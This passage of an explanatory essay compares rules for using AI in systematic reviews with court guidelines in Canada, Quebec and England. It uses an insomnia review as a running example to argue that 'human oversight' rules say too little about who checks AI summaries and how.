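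Even if a tool has a good published evaluation, the researcher may have to pilot it on some of her own papers if nobody has tested it on trials like those in the insomnia review. Flemyng and colleagues acknowledge that this takes time and skill, and that review authors will have to decide whether the gain is worth it. With 60 papers to review, a pilot might not be worth the effort.

### Rules for judges

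Judges also have to review long documents, and nobody else can take responsibility for their decisions. *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), the Canadian Judicial Council's first guidelines on the subject, begins with a preamble against delegating judicial decisions. Eleven courts have since told *Canadian Lawyer* that the council's principles shape how their judges use generative AI.

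The Canadian Judicial Council published a second edition of its AI guidelines on 20 October 2026. Mach (2026) writes in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that the emphasis has moved from raising awareness of the risks to encouraging judges to use AI within limits. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Tom Macintosh Zheng, who tracks court cases with invented citations, told Mach that lawyers and adjudicators keep asking him which tasks are suitable for AI.

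Individual judges will not usually have to disclose that they used AI, just as they don't disclose help from a law clerk or a spelling checker, but courts must be open about which tools they use and be ready to explain how they tested and approved them. Systematic reviewers, by contrast, must declare each use that involves judgement. Judges have always relied on other people's summaries, so the comparison with a clerk has some force, but a person who suspects that the judge overlooked part of the testimony may not know that a model summarised it.

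In *Summarize This?*, published a week later in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, Salyzyn (2026) discussed one feature of the new guidance. Her earlier Slaw column, *Canadian Courts and Generative AI*, explained why summaries of facts worry her. A model can introduce bias through its choice of words, and a judge may copy those words into the judgment, yet people tend to treat such summaries as low-risk because the judge still makes the decision. Salyzyn cites research in which ChatGPT's reference letters called men "respectful" and women "warm". A checker who compares each fact in a summary with the transcript could miss this kind of bias.

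Salyzyn also points out that reviewers catch absurd mistakes more easily than ordinary ones. In her example about medical transcripts, a doctor will remember whether a patient claimed to have seen an alien, but perhaps not whether the pain started in the foot or the calf. She wants courts to examine these supporting uses more carefully and demand better evidence about the tools' accuracy and bias, but not to avoid the technology.

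Quebec's senior judges set stricter limits in September 2026. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), judges there may use AI for a strictly descriptive summary of what was said, by whom and in what order, but not to decide what is relevant or credible. The four courts had no authorised, secure AI tool at the time, and the judges considered commercial tools too opaque.

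This rule lets a judge check every statement in the summary against the source. Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, calls the distinction unworkable and says it rules out one of AI's strengths, pointing out inconsistencies. A more basic difficulty is that a model that reduces 50 pages of testimony to two has to leave out most of it, and choosing what to leave out is a decision about relevance. A summary that states no conclusions can still omit the sentence on which the case depends.

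### What does "human oversight" require?

Most of these rules depend on people supervising the model, but few specify what those people should do. In Cochrane's *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Ella Flemyng describes the position statement as "a clear, shared standard". The statement's reporting rules are fairly clear, but on oversight it tells authors to weigh the benefits of AI against the risk of errors, and adds that a framework to guide them is still in development. One team could check every number against the papers while another skimmed the finished table, and both could say they had used human oversight.

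The Quebec judges prohibit giving a model the parties' documents unless someone has verified the contents, because the documents might contain hidden instructions. They don't explain what counts as verification. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, promises "strict safeguards and robust testing". Salyzyn calls the general habit of promising checks without specifying them "add human oversight and stir".

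Keeping such rules general makes some sense because a sample size and a summary need different checks, and a detailed procedure could be out of date within a year. But a vague rule lets people count a quick look as a safeguard, and physicians who looked quickly at faulty drafts missed most of them.

The official Canadian guide *Overview of Artificial Intelligence Common Legal Research Tools* is more specific. It tells users of one tool to compare the tool's summaries with the full text, and anyone can tell whether a user has done this. The comparison requires reading the full text, so a summary saves little time unless the user reads it to decide which cases to open.

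A useful rule would specify who checks, what they compare the output with, how much they check and what happens if they find errors. For the insomnia review, one person might compare every main result with the quoted passage. A second person could extract the data from six randomly chosen papers without seeing the model's table. If the table lacked more than 5% of the facts the second person found, the team would extract the main results from all 60 papers by hand. Six papers give only a rough estimate of how much the table misses, and another team might choose a different limit, but readers could see what the team had checked and decide whether it was enough.
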